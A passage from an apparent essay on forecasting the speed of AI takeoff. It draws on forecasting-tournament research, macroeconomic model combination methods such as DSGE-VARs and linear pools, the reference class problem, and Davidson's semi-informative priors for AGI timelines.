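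### What accurate forecasters write

People may also tick a box without having used the method. To check, Karvetski and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise reference classes in forecasters' written explanations. Its ratings correlated with human readers' ratings at 0.52.

Among 485 paid online workers in the 2019 tournament, the classifier's rating of how much forecasters used reference classes correlated with accuracy at 0.18. In the Good Judgment Project, the correlation was 0.32 across 1,948 yearly records of individual forecasters. Squaring these correlations shows that the use of reference classes is associated with about 3% and 10% of the variation in accuracy. In the fourth year, the classifier's rating correlated with accuracy at 0.33, compared with 0.15 for forecasters' self-reports, so the earlier reliance on self-reports had probably understated the relationship.

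Accurate forecasters also tended to discuss considerations that pointed in opposite directions. This habit's correlation with accuracy was 0.20 in the 2019 tournament and 0.28 in the Good Judgment Project. Good explanations therefore tended to contain both precedents and an argument about the specific case, though the study did not measure how much weight forecasters gave each.

These correlations may have other causes. According to *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), accurate forecasters had greater cognitive ability and political knowledge, and spent longer deliberating. Such people may use reference classes more often and also be accurate for other reasons. Random assignment to training increased the use of reference classes, but by only about two percentage points on the classifier's scale after adjusting for the length of the explanation. That increase looks too small to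 explain most of the training's benefit, although the classifier may have missed reference classes that people considered but didn't write down.

### Small updates

Atanasov and colleagues studied how 515 forecasters revised their probabilities. They randomly split each person's questions into two halves, then used the person's updating habits on one half to predict that person's accuracy on the other.

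The average revision was 20 percentage points. Other things equal, a forecaster who typically revised by 10 points had a predicted Brier score of 0.33, compared with 0.39 for one who revised by 31 (lower scores are better). Forecasters who revised more often were also more accurate. After their promotion, superforecasters revised by 11 points on average and made about five forecasts per question, while ordinary forecasters made two.

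Reacting less to news would have made people's forecasts less accurate. When the researchers recalculated final forecasts with every revision up to 30% smaller, scores became as much as 4% worse. Making revisions 20 to 30% larger improved scores by 0.3%, so if anything people were revising slightly too little. Those who made small revisions did well mainly because their first forecasts were good and needed less correction. Frequent updaters' first forecasts were no better than other people's, but their final forecasts were more accurate.

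A base rate may help by leading forecasters to make smaller revisions. Training made revisions 12% smaller, and this change accounted for an estimated 29% of the training's effect on accuracy, with an uncertainty range of 9 to 55%. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that people who start from a stable historical rate give less weight to each new detail. The experiment randomised the training but not the size of the revisions, so the 29% estimate holds only if nothing else linked small revisions with accuracy.

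### Bias, information and noise

A forecast can improve through less bias, more information, or less noise. Suppose someone has to predict whether two tosses of a fair coin will both come up heads, which has a probability of 25%. If they think the coin comes up heads 60% of the time, their forecast will be biased upward, to 36%. If they learn that the first toss was heads and raise their forecast to 50%, they are using information. If they raise it to 50% after hearing about an unrelated toss, they are adding noise.

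Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues built a statistical model in *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021) to separate these effects in the project's data. They examined forecasts made 30 days before the answer was known, on yes-or-no questions that were open for at most 180 days. The table shows how much the Brier score fell through each route, as a percentage of the comparison group's score.

| Change | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
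|---|---|---|---|
| Training people who work alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training people in teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Putting trained people in teams | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecaster teams instead of ordinary trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

The project designed the training to reduce bias, but nearly all of its benefit came from reducing noise. The researchers think base rates may have steadied people's judgments and practice with numbers may have helped them turn vague hunches into consistent probabilities. The result depends on their definition of noise as any variation unrelated to the outcome. That definition covers much of what others call overconfidence, since random scatter pushes forecasts too close to 0% or 100%.

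Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that a simple average also improves forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. Averaging ten takeoff models would likewise reduce the effect of their separate errors, but if all ten left out the same bottleneck, the average would leave it out too.

In the same data, only about 19% of the questions ended in a change from the status quo. Answering 19% every time would have given a Brier score of about 0.15 on the ordinary scale, while untrained people working alone scored 0.21 and trained ones 0.19. Even someone who didn't know the exact rate would have scored 0.17 or better by always answering with any fixed number between 10% and 30%. The volunteers therefore had most of the same trouble as the experts in Tetlock's earlier study, since their use of case details made their forecasts worse than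 a sensible fixed number.

Trained teams scored 0.14, slightly better than the constant, and superforecasters scored 0.08, which was much better. No fixed base rate could have produced the superforecasters' score, so they must have drawn real information from the individual cases. This is the tournament's best evidence for combining base rates with case details. The scores are also a reason to shrink an unproven forecaster's estimate strongly towards the base rate, and a proven forecaster's much less.

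### Structured analogies

A forecaster who can think of a few similar cases, but not enough for a useful base rate, can use structured analogies. Experts list past cases, rate how similar each is to the present one, and match each past case's outcome to a possible outcome of the present one. An administrator then derives the forecast by a set procedure, so the experts can't adjust the answer to fit their intuition.

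In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) compared experts' unaided forecasts of decisions in eight conflicts with forecasts from structured analogies. The unaided forecasts were right 32% of the time, little better than chance, and those from structured analogies were right 46% of the time. The figure rose to 60% among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. These experts may have been more accurate because they knew more or had easier conflicts to predict. With only eight conflicts, a few unusual outcomes could also change the results considerably.

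*Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, a thesis from Victoria University of Wellington, compared structured analogies with role play, in which people acted out the roles of the parties to a conflict. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 45% of the time, and those from role play 62%. Game theorists were right about a third of the time, no better than unaided experts. Role play is closer to a causal model than to a reference class, because its forecast comes from the interaction between the parties. A simulation can therefore beat analogies when good precedents are scarce, but the game theorists' results show that formal training in a theory of conflict is not enough to forecast conflicts well.

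### Machine forecasters and two kinds of question

In 2026 AI systems reached the level of superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Half of the benchmark's questions are dataset questions, which a program generates from time series such as share prices and economic statistics. AI systems matched superforecasters on these in May. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. By July a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on these too.

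For a dataset question, forecasters can calculate a base rate or trend from the series. For a market question, they see the platform's price from ten days before the forecast is due, which summarises other people's judgment. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that copying this price would score 70.9 on the benchmark's index, where higher is better and always forecasting 50% scores 50. Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6. The benchmark's baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it.

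The best humans and the best AI systems thus improved on a good starting estimate by a few points. Statistics can supply that estimate when there is a long series of relevant outcomes, but there is none for takeoff. High scores on dataset questions are therefore weak evidence that a forecaster, human or AI, can predict takeoff speed.

### Limits for takeoff forecasts

Most tournament questions closed within a few months, and forecasters could correct their errors as the deadline approached, whereas a takeoff forecast may cover a decade. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation, so knowledge of a subject can still help over such periods. But the researchers chose variables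 that rarely change, to give forecasters a fair chance.

In the Good Judgment Project, too, "no change" was the right answer about four times in five. Takeoff is by definition a change, and even the status quo in AI is ambiguous. AI already improves every year, so "no change" could mean that progress continues at the same pace or keeps accelerating at the same rate. Over ten years, those assumptions lead to very different forecasts. A low base rate of political upheaval also doesn't transfer to AI, where superforecasters have underestimated several milestones.

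The advice about small updates has a similar limit. Atanasov and colleagues caution that it may fail where news arrives in a few highly informative steps, as in clinical drug trials. They found the same pattern on questions that ended in change, and their questions included the Arab Spring, so the pattern doesn't depend entirely on quiet periods. But if an AI company showed that its systems could run a whole research programme without human help, a forecaster who had thought this was years away should make a large revision at once.

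## How macroeconomists combine statistical and causal models

Macroeconomists forecast growth and inflation with both statistical and causal models, and they can check the forecasts against new data every quarter. They have also spent more than fifty years testing ways to combine forecasts. Takeoff forecasters can learn from that record, although it comes from economies that usually change slowly.

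A statistical model extends past patterns without explaining them. The simplest ones predict that a variable will return to its past average, which is a base rate, or that it will stay at its latest value, which economists call a random walk. A vector autoregression (VAR) predicts several variables at once from the recent values of all of them. With seven variables and four past quarters of each, every equation has 29 coefficients, too many to estimate precisely from a few decades of quarterly data.

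A structural model is a causal model that derives outcomes from people's behaviour. The standard kind is the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model. In a widely used version by Frank Smets and Raf Wouters, households decide how much to work, spend and invest, while firms set prices that they can change only occasionally. A central bank adjusts interest rates in response. The equations describe how households, firms and the central bank adjust to random shocks, such as shocks to technology.

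### How the two kinds compare

Edge and Gürkaynak (2010), in *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?*, tested the structural Smets–Wouters model on US data from 1992 to 2006. They re-estimated it at each forecast date, using only the figures available at the time, and compared it with a VAR and with the Greenbook, the forecast that Federal Reserve staff make by judgment. The Smets–Wouters model had the smallest errors for growth and inflation at almost every horizon, but the Greenbook did better on inflation at very short horizons.

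But all three forecasts were poor. For the next quarter and beyond, the structural model's inflation forecasts explained almost none of the variation in inflation, and its growth forecasts explained less than a tenth of the variation in growth. Six quarters ahead, the 95% range around its inflation forecast was 3.6 percentage points wide. A constant equal to the period's average did about as well as any of the three, and often better, although nobody could have known that average in advance. Combining the three forecasts improved them little.

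Edge and Gürkaynak suggest that successful policy may explain this. If a central bank offsets every rise in inflation that it can foresee, only surprises remain, and even a correct model will forecast badly. Earlier research had found the Greenbook's inflation forecasts excellent, but it covered a period when inflation swung widely. A wrong model would also forecast badly when there is little to predict, so we can't use forecasts from a calm period to tell good models from bad ones. Causal models of takeoff have the same problem. If AI has so far progressed along a steady trend, a model's fit to that trend does not show that its account of automated research is right.

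Judgment did better in *Forecasting Inflation* (Faust and Wright, 2013), a broader comparison in which surveys of forecasters beat models, often by a wide margin. A very simple rule was competitive with the surveys. It starts from the survey's estimate of current inflation and moves gradually towards the survey's long-run forecast, so it combines recent information with a long-run estimate that gets more weight as the horizon lengthens.

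### Growth rates return to the average

Over longer periods, the most useful statistical pattern is that unusual growth seldom lasts. In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, Pritchett and Summers (2014) argue that forecasts for China and India relied too heavily on those countries' recent success. Across countries, the correlation between growth in one decade and growth in the next has ranged from 0.24 to 0.36, so past growth accounts for only about 6 to 13% of the variation in later growth.

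Pritchett and Summers put average growth in output per person at about 2% a year, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Suppose the correlation between decades is 0.3 and the spread stays the same. Three forecasting rules then have these typical errors:

- Assuming that each country repeats its last decade gives an error of 2.4 points.
- Predicting 2% for every country gives an error of 2.0 points.
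- Predicting 2% plus 0.3 times the country's past deviation from 2% gives an error of 1.9 points.

Extrapolation performs worse than ignoring the country's record, as it does whenever the correlation is below 0.5. The third rule, the shrinkage formula from project estimation, performs best, but only narrowly, because a country's past contains little information about its future.

China's output per person grew by 9.7% a year from 2000 to 2010. Adjusted for China's income level, the regression predicted 5.0% a year for 2013–2023 and 3.3% for the following decade. At those rates China's economy would reach about $21 trillion in 2033, compared with $60 trillion if it kept growing at the old rate. The outcome is still uncertain, partly because the data are in dispute. Official figures show growth of 5.2% in the first three quarters of 2025, above the regression's forecast of 3.3%, while Rhodium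 Group's *China's Economy* (2025) estimates less than 3% for the year, which is below the forecast.

The rule also misses exceptions such as China and India, where growth accelerated in the 1980s and again in the 1990s, although regression to the mean would have predicted a slowdown. Pritchett and Summers found that growth in developing countries often changes abruptly, so a smooth forecast with a narrow range is likely to be overconfident.

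Extending AI's current pace of progress for ten years means using the rule that did worst in this comparison, which is a reason for caution. But the figure of 0.3 does not apply to AI, because it comes from many countries whose average growth is known, and AI has no comparable group. Whether the long-run growth of the world economy can serve as a reference class instead depends on how closely AI resembles earlier changes in growth.

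### Weighting two forecasts

The most direct way to combine two forecasts is to average them. In 1969 John Bates and Clive Granger worked out the weights that make the average as accurate as possible. Suppose neither forecast is biased, their errors have standard deviations σ1 and σ2, and the correlation between the errors is ρ. If the first forecast gets weight *w* and the second gets 1 − *w*, the variance of the combined error is

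*w*²σ1² + (1 − *w*)²σ2² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)ρσ1σ2

This is smallest when

*w* = (σ2² − ρσ1σ2) / (σ1² + σ2² − 2ρσ1σ2)

For example, let one forecast have a typical error of 1 and the other an error of 2.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the better forecast | Error with the best weights | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.32 |
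| 0.8 | 1.33 | 0.89 | 1.43 |

If the errors are uncorrelated, the worse forecast should get a fifth of the weight, and including it reduces the error by 11%. At a correlation of 0.3 the reduction is only 2%, and at 0.5 the worse forecast should get no weight. In general, its best weight is zero when ρ equals σ1/σ2 and negative when ρ is higher. The weight turns negative because the worse forecast then mostly repeats the better one's errors in exaggerated form, so subtracting some of it helps cancel them. Few forecasters would trust a negative weight, since it depends on knowing the correlation accurately.

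Takeoff forecasters shouldn't weight methods by accuracy alone. Two causal models that use the same estimate of returns to research will tend to be wrong together, so the second adds little even if it is nearly as accurate as the first. A base rate from past technologies may be less accurate than either model and still deserve some weight, because its errors probably have different causes. It would lose that advantage if the forecaster had also used those technologies to set the models' parameters.

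### Why equal weights often win

Bates–Granger weights are optimal only if the forecaster knows the sizes of the forecasts' errors and their correlation. In practice the forecaster must estimate these, and a simple average is often more accurate. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews fifty years of evidence for this result, which economists call the forecast combination puzzle. In the first of Spyros Makridakis's forecasting competitions, which used 1,001 data series, the simple average beat the individual methods. In the fourth, which used 100,000 series, an equally weighted combination came third for yearly data.

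The usual explanation is that errors in estimating the weights reduce accuracy more than better weights would improve it. Suppose two forecasts have typical errors of 1 and 1.2, with a correlation of 0.5. The best weight on the first is 0.68, giving a combined error of 0.93. Equal weights give 0.95, so the best weights reduce the error by only about 2%. If the errors follow a bell curve and their pattern never changes, the forecaster needs about 25 past outcomes before estimated weights can be expected to beat equal ones. With fewer, chance differences between the two forecasts' track records distort the weights too much.

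Equal weights can also be a bad choice. In the same calculation, with errors of 1 and 2 and the correlation unchanged, about four past outcomes would be enough to make estimating the weights worthwhile. Equal weights work well when the forecasts are of similar quality, but a poor forecast can spoil the average. Wang and colleagues report that dropping the weakest methods before averaging often helps.

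Researchers still disagree about the full explanation. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) puts more emphasis on errors in the underlying models, which can swamp the effect of even large differences in weights. If so, many studies could not have detected a real advantage for better weights. *The Simulacrum* (2026) trains a neural network on simulated series for which the right weights are known, to try to avoid estimating weights from a short record. The second-placed method in Makridakis's fourth competition also learned its weights across many series. Sophisticated weights can therefore outperform simple ones when there are enough similar cases to learn from.

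No AI takeoff has been completed, so forecasters have no data from which to estimate weights. This favours roughly equal weights for methods that seem about equally credible. Simulated takeoffs can't supply the missing data because they would follow the forecaster's own assumptions. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) calls equal performance a plausible default when forecasters are uncertain which source is better. It also shows that, under this assumption, the best weights maximise the expected disagreement among the forecasts being combined. If four of five takeoff forecasts are variants of one model, giving each forecast a fifth of the weight would therefore put too much weight on that model.

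### Theory as a prior

A forecaster can also combine the two kinds of model before either produces a forecast. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is what the forecaster believes before seeing the data, and the estimate lies between the prior and what the data alone suggest. Del Negro and Schorfheide (2003), in *Priors from General Equilibrium Models for VARs*, used a structural model to supply the prior for a VAR of output growth, inflation and interest rates. The result is called a DSGE-VAR, and it works roughly as follows:

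1. Generate artificial data from the structural model.
2. Add them to the real data. The ratio of artificial to real observations, λ, sets the weight on theory.
3. Estimate the VAR on the combined data.

In practice, the researchers removed the randomness of step 1 by calculating the averages that an infinitely large artificial sample would have. When λ = 0, theory has no effect on the estimate. As λ grows, the VAR behaves more and more like the structural model. In a simplified case with one coefficient, suppose the theory implies a value of 0.9, the estimate from the data alone is 0.5, and λ is 0.6. If every observation is equally informative, the combined estimate is (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.5)/1.6 = 0.65.

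The researchers chose the λ for which the combined model gave the observed history the highest probability, averaged over the model's possible parameters. A very low λ spreads probability over many patterns that never occurred, and a very high one nearly rules out some that did. The best value was usually about 0.6, which is equivalent to adding 48 artificial quarters of data to 80 real ones.

They tested forecasts made between 1975 and 1997. The table shows how much smaller the DSGE-VAR's errors were than those of a VAR without a prior and a VAR with the Minnesota prior, which pulls each variable towards a random walk and is not based on economic theory.

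| Quarters ahead | Growth: no prior | Growth: Minnesota | Inflation: no prior | Inflation: Minnesota | Interest rate: no prior | Interest rate: Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 1.1% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 7.3% | −7.6% |
| 4 | 15.1% | 5.8% | 8.8% | 4.8% | 5.0% | −1.9% |
| 8 | 12.4% | 4.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% | 8.4% | −0.2% |
| 16 | 19.1% | 21.6% | 13.2% | 10.1% | 5.8% | 2.4% |

The large gains over a VAR without a prior come mostly from shrinkage, since the Minnesota prior achieved nearly as much one quarter ahead. The comparison with the Minnesota prior is a better measure of what economic theory added. The gain over that prior was small at short horizons, and negative for interest rates, but substantial for growth and inflation four years ahead. Del Negro and Schorfheide did not test whether the differences were statistically significant, and they caution that the results are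 specific to their models.

Accuracy was similar for any λ between about 0.5 and 5, but fell sharply when theory got nearly all the weight. A forecaster therefore didn't need to choose the weight precisely, as long as they used both sources. The best weight on theory also tended to rise with the horizon, because small errors in a statistical model's coefficients compound as it projects further ahead.

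A takeoff forecaster could similarly use a causal model as the prior for a statistical model of AI progress. The data could then help determine how much weight to give the causal model, but they would all come from before takeoff. They might show that the causal model describes human-led research well, yet reveal little about research that AI does alone.

Mattias Villani's steady-state prior, published in 2009, uses a smaller piece of outside knowledge, the long-run level of each variable. Suppose a model predicts next quarter's inflation as φ times this quarter's inflation plus *c*. Its long-run forecast is *c*/(1 − φ). If *c* is 0.2, that forecast is 2% when φ is 0.9 but 4% when φ is 0.95, so a small error in φ can change the long-run forecast a lot. Villani rewrote the VAR in terms of each variable's distance from its long-run level, so that the forecaster can place a prior directly on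 that level, for example near 2% for inflation if the central bank has a 2% target. Faust and Wright's glide path has a similar anchor, and its success supports the idea, though it isn't a test of Villani's method.

A steady-state prior works best when people agree more about the long-run level than about the path to it. Forecasters of AI takeoff disagree about whether such a level exists. A forecaster who assumes that AI progress will return to its historical pace has already ruled out a lasting acceleration. A steady-state prior for takeoff would therefore need to be wide, or assign probabilities to several possible long-run rates of progress.

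### Pooling whole distributions

An average of two best guesses leaves out how uncertain each forecaster is. Pooling combines their full probability distributions. The most common method is the linear pool, which averages the probabilities:

*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

The weights add up to 1, and the same formula applies to each point of a distribution. A logarithmic pool multiplies the probabilities instead, after raising each to the power of its weight, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For a yes-or-no event, this means multiplying the odds:

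odds = odds₁^*w*₁ × odds₂^*w*₂ × …

If one model gives a 2% chance of a recession and another gives 50%, an equally weighted linear pool gives 26%. An equally weighted logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the odds, which are 1 to 49 and 1 to 1, and gives odds of 1 to 7, or 12.5%. The logarithmic pool is more sensitive to confident forecasts, and it gives an event zero probability if any model with a positive weight does.

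The two methods also give different results when models disagree. Suppose one model predicts growth of 2% and another 6%, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. The linear pool has an average of 4%, a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and separate peaks near 2% and 6%. The logarithmic pool has a standard deviation of 1 point and a single peak at 4%, an outcome that is unlikely under both models. That is reasonable if the models are noisy measurements of the same thing, but not if they describe rival mechanisms and only one can be right.

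Linear pools have the opposite weakness. Wang and colleagues explain that disagreement between forecasts widens the pool, so it can be underconfident even when each forecast is well calibrated. If the original forecasts are too narrow, the extra width can correct for this. Takeoff models often rest on incompatible assumptions, for example about whether a shortage of computing power will hold back research. A linear pool is the safer choice for such models because it keeps both possibilities visible.

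Forecasters can choose a pool's weights from its record. John Geweke and Gianni Amisano studied linear pools whose weights maximise the average logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the pool assigned to what happened. A common alternative, Bayesian model averaging, weights each model by the probability that it is the true one. As data accumulate, that method usually puts nearly all the weight on a single model, even if every model is wrong, whereas an optimal pool can continue to divide the weight among several. But an optimal pool's weights have to be estimated, and Wang and colleagues cite simulations in which estimated weights performed worse when the record was short.

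Fixed weights become a problem when different models do well at different times. Suppose that for ten quarters in a row, model A gives the observed outcome twice the probability that model B does. Bayesian averaging then moves the odds from even to 1,024 to 1 in favour of A. If B then becomes the better model by the same margin, the odds take another ten quarters to return to even. One remedy is to discount old evidence, for instance by raising the odds to the power 0.8 before each update. The odds in favour of A then reach only about 22 to 1 after ten quarters, and B overtakes A after three more quarters.

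Marco Del Negro, Raiden Hasegawa and Frank Schorfheide developed a method for combining forecasts with weights that change over time, and applied it to two DSGE models of the US economy, one of which included problems in financial markets. That model forecast better than the other in periods of financial distress and worse in calm ones. The weights changed quickly enough for the combined forecasts to improve on those from equal weights, fixed optimal weights and Bayesian model averaging.

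Forecasters need a steady supply of outcomes to keep updating the weights they give to different models. A takeoff forecaster could score models each quarter on nearer-term quantities, such as benchmark results or the measured speed of research, and adjust the weights accordingly, but these scores wouldn't directly test what the models imply about later stages of takeoff.

### When the economy changes

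The strongest argument for causal models is that some changes break past patterns. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas pointed out that statistical relationships depend on how people expect the government to behave. Suppose firms have tended to hire more when prices rose, because they took higher prices as a sign of higher demand. A government might try to create jobs by raising inflation. Once firms expected the inflation, they would stop taking it as a sign of demand, and the relationship would disappear. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, implies that forecasting the effects of a new policy requires a model of why people behave as they do.

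Del Negro and Schorfheide tested their method on such a change, the Federal Reserve's more aggressive response to inflation after 1979. Using data up to the middle of that year, they forecast how variable inflation would be under the old policy and the new one. The policy made no difference to the forecast when they gave theory no weight, but when they included theory, the stronger response reduced the predicted variability to roughly what later occurred. The method failed to predict that growth would also become steadier. The test also favored the method, because they took the strength of the new policy from studies of the later period.

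Trends in AI progress are open to the same critique, since they come from a period when humans did most of the research. A causal model at least has a term for research labour that the forecaster can change. This is a reason to keep such a model in the forecast even if simple trends have predicted AI progress better so far.

But causal models can also fail when conditions change. Michael Clements and David Hendry argue that, of these changes, shifts in a variable's average level harm forecasts most. Many economic models assume that the variable will return to its old average, so after a shift their forecasts keep missing in the same direction. A cruder rule that follows the latest data recovers sooner, even though it includes no causal explanation.

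Suppose growth varies randomly around 2% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and its average then jumps to 6%. Three rules handle the jump differently:

| Rule | Typical error in calm periods | Average miss in the first four quarters after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 2% | 1.0 | 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| Predict the latest value | 1.4 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| Start from 2%, and move the forecast by half of each error | 1.15 | 4, 2, 1, 0.5 |

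The rule that recovers fastest from the break is the least accurate in calm periods. This is consistent with Edge and Gürkaynak's results, in which a constant forecast beat a random walk during fourteen calm years.

The financial crisis of 2007–2009 was a break of this kind. Edge and Gürkaynak found that the structural model, a VAR and a survey of commercial forecasters all failed to predict the recession a year ahead. The commercial forecasters then adjusted faster than the models because they followed monthly data and the news. The structural model had no financial sector and no lower limit on interest rates, so it lacked the mechanisms that mattered most and at one point implied deeply negative rates. The causal model was therefore little help in forecasting a change that its builders had not anticipated.

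The Lucas critique and Clements and Hendry's argument apply to different situations. A causal model helps when the forecaster knows what is about to change and the model represents it, while adaptive rules help when the change is unexpected or the model lacks the relevant mechanism. Takeoff has elements of both, because forecasters can anticipate that AI will take over research labour but may be wrong about what becomes the next bottleneck.

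Clements and Hendry recommend adding some or all of a causal model's latest error to its next forecast, which makes the forecasts more adaptive while keeping the model. If a takeoff model had predicted a pace of 1.5 times the earlier rate and evaluators measured 2 times, a full correction would raise the next prediction by 0.5. Such measurements are still very uncertain, so part of that gap may be noise. A partial correction would be more sensible until several predictions in a row miss in the same direction.

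## Choosing reference classes and turning them into probabilities

Pritchett and Summers could compare China with dozens of other countries that had growth data, but a takeoff forecaster has no ready-made reference class. Choosing classes and deriving a base rate from each therefore takes judgment, and different choices can change the answer a hundredfold.

### One case, many classes

*On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) reproduces a passage in which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach considers the probability that a forty-year-old man with tuberculosis will die. Forty-year-old men and people with tuberculosis die at different rates, and he belongs to both groups and many more. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among these groups the reference class problem. Reichenbach advised using "the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics".

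Reichenbach's rule, which is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics, works well when one class contains the other. But neither the class of forty-year-old men nor the class of tuberculosis patients contains the other. Forty-year-old men with tuberculosis are a narrower class than either, but there may be few records of them, and the rule doesn't specify how few is too few. For AI takeoff, the narrowest class contains only AI takeoff itself, and nobody knows its outcome yet.

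*The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that the problem affects more than the frequency theory of probability. It also arises in versions of the theories that define probability as a share of equally possible outcomes, a degree of evidential support, a physical tendency or a degree of belief. Hájek calls the versions that seem to avoid it "no-theory" theories because they leave unclear why probability should guide anyone's reasoning. For example, someone who accepts any consistent set of beliefs needs no reference class, but also has no grounds for calling a forecast of 5% more reasonable than one of 50%.

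Hájek separates the question of what the man's probability of death really is from the question of which probability to rely on. He answers the first by saying that every probability is conditional, so the man has one probability of death given his age and another given his disease, and the two don't conflict. He concedes that the second question remains a problem.

### Tests for a class

Forecasters can still rule out bad classes, first by checking whether the same causes produce the outcome in the class and in the new case. In 2020 the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether Ghislaine Maxwell, who was in jail awaiting trial, would be alive on 1 January 2021. A commenter on *Multitudinous outside views* recalls that one forecaster started from the death rate of American women aged 58, which gave a 0.3% chance of death, and thought 10% was implausibly high. That death rate was based on plenty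 of data, but the commenter objected that most of the risk in Maxwell's case did not come from natural death.

A forecaster should also fix the rule for including cases before looking at their outcomes. *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* describes how legal disputes over toxic exposure, property values and drug smuggling can depend on how the court classifies a person or thing, which makes the statistics easy to manipulate. Lawyers have an obvious motive to choose the classification that helps their side, and people who want AI takeoff to look fast or slow can choose their cases the same way. They can limit this bias by writing down a rule such as "every technology on this published list" and keeping any cases that turn out to be inconvenient.

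The class also needs enough cases. Suppose it has five cases, and one had the outcome. If every underlying rate seemed equally likely beforehand, there is a 90% chance that the true rate lies between about 6% and 58%. If 20 of 100 cases had the outcome, the range narrows to roughly 14% to 27%. As the project studies showed, closer matching quickly reduces the number of cases.

Finally, a good class should predict cases that the forecaster set aside. *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* proposes using model selection, the statistical methods for choosing between models of different complexity. A doctor could use half of a hospital's records to calculate death rates by age, by disease and by both, use each set of rates to predict deaths in the other half, and keep the classification with the lowest Brier score. If the first half contained only four 40-year-old men with tuberculosis,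 their death rate would probably predict worse than the rate for all tuberculosis patients. On this test, a class has "reliable statistics" if they predict the other half well. No AI takeoff has been completed, so forecasters can't test a class on one, but they could set aside each past technology in turn and check whether the others predict it.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

The most detailed attempt to turn reference classes into a probability about AI is Davidson (2021), *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which estimated when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. Davidson defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what someone should believe if they knew how long and how hard people had tried to build AGI, and that they had not succeeded, but nothing else about their progress.

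He started with Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so that something that has never happened doesn't get zero probability. The field of AI began in 1956, so there had been 64 failures by the end of 2020. The rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance over the sixteen years to the end of 2036.

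But the same rule would have given AI's founders a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten years. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial. It is 99% with monthly trials and 83% with two-year trials.

Davidson's remedy is to keep the imaginary success but add more imaginary failures. The rule follows in three steps:

1. Let *p* be the chance of success on the first trial. One success in 1/*p* imaginary trials represents this belief.
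2. After *n* real failures, the record contains one success in *n* + 1/*p* trials.
3. The chance of success on the next trial is therefore 1/(*n* + 1/*p*).

Multiplying the chances of failure over the next *m* trials, most terms cancel, and the chance of at least one success is

*m* / (*n* + 1/*p* + *m* − 1)

With *p* = 1/300, *n* = 64 and *m* = 16, the probability is 16/379, or 4.2%. Laplace's rule is the case where *p* = 1/2.

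Using a single imaginary success is a choice. Using more, with *p* unchanged, expresses greater confidence in *p*, so each failure changes the estimate less. Davidson preferred between half a success and one. Using half instead of one only lowers the estimate from 4.2% to 3.6%.

#### How a class sets *p*

Davidson chose *p* so that the formula would match the record of a reference class. His most relevant class was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. The 11 successes he listed took a median of 75 years. The formula gives success a 50% chance of arriving within 1/*p* − 1 trials, so using this median directly would set *p* to 1/76 and give about a 10% chance of AGI by 2036.

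But the list contained only successes. To allow for this, he also made a cautious estimate of a 25% chance of success within a century, which makes *p* about 1/300. Fitting *p* to a period of time also removes the problem with the length of a trial. A forecaster who prefers monthly trials can set *p* to about 1/3,600 and get nearly the same answers.

The table shows all four of his classes, with the chance of AGI by 2036 that the formula gives for each value of *p*.

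| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a field is trying to build | above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | above 0.5%; 4.2%; 12% |
| High-impact technologies under development in 2020 | below 1/100, or more strictly 1/300 | below 8.9%, or 4.2% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 7.7% |
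| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 6.4% |

The second class is a check on the method. If ten fields are each trying to build something transformative, assigning a high *p* to all of them would imply more revolutions per decade than seems credible. The third class includes only two past events. The conjectures have the best data, but Davidson considered them the least informative because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI.

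He called all of these arguments fairly weak and settled on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. If *p* is 1/300, 64 years without AGI lower the annual chance only to 1/364, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries would not be surprised by that record.

#### What counts as a trial

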